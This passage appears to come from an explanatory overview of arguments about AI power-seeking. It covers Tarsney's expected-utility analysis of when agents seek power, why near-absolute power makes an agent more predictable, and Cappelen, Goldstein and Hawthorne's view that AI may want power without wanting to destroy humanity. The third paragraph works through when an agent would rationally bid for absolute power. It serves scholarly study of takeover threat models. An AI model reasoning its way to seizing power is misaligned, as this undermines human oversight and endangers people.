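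More information about the distribution can determine which choice is more likely. With utilities 1, m and 0, ruling out an outcome gives (1 + m)/2 and picking one gives (3 + m)/5, so ruling one out is better when m is above 1/3. If all three utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so the agent rules out an outcome with probability 2/3. The incompleteness therefore comes from how little Tarsney assumes, and a defender of power as a predictor could reply by learning more about how agents acquire their utilities.

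Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power has some truth but may have limited predictive use. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so his definitions of power often can't rank the options. *Absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception, because no situation can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes. An agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power may therefore be easier to predict than one living among many rivals.

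The best objection to this exception is that having power is different from trying to get it. Suppose an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1, with absolute power giving it 1 and a failed bid for that power giving it 0. If the agent can expect 0.9 by leaving things as they are, it should make the attempt only if the chance of success exceeds 90%. If it can expect only 0.1, it should try if the chance exceeds 10%. Tarsney accepts that serious drawbacks to seeking power, or good prospects without more of it, can outweigh its attraction.

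In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) discuss, in reply to critics, how strongly AI systems would want power. They are sympathetic to the point that such systems may want power, but not enough to destroy humanity. A state that seeks power, for example, may still care somewhat about people in other states. They cite Gallow and say that the exact force of these arguments is still under investigation.
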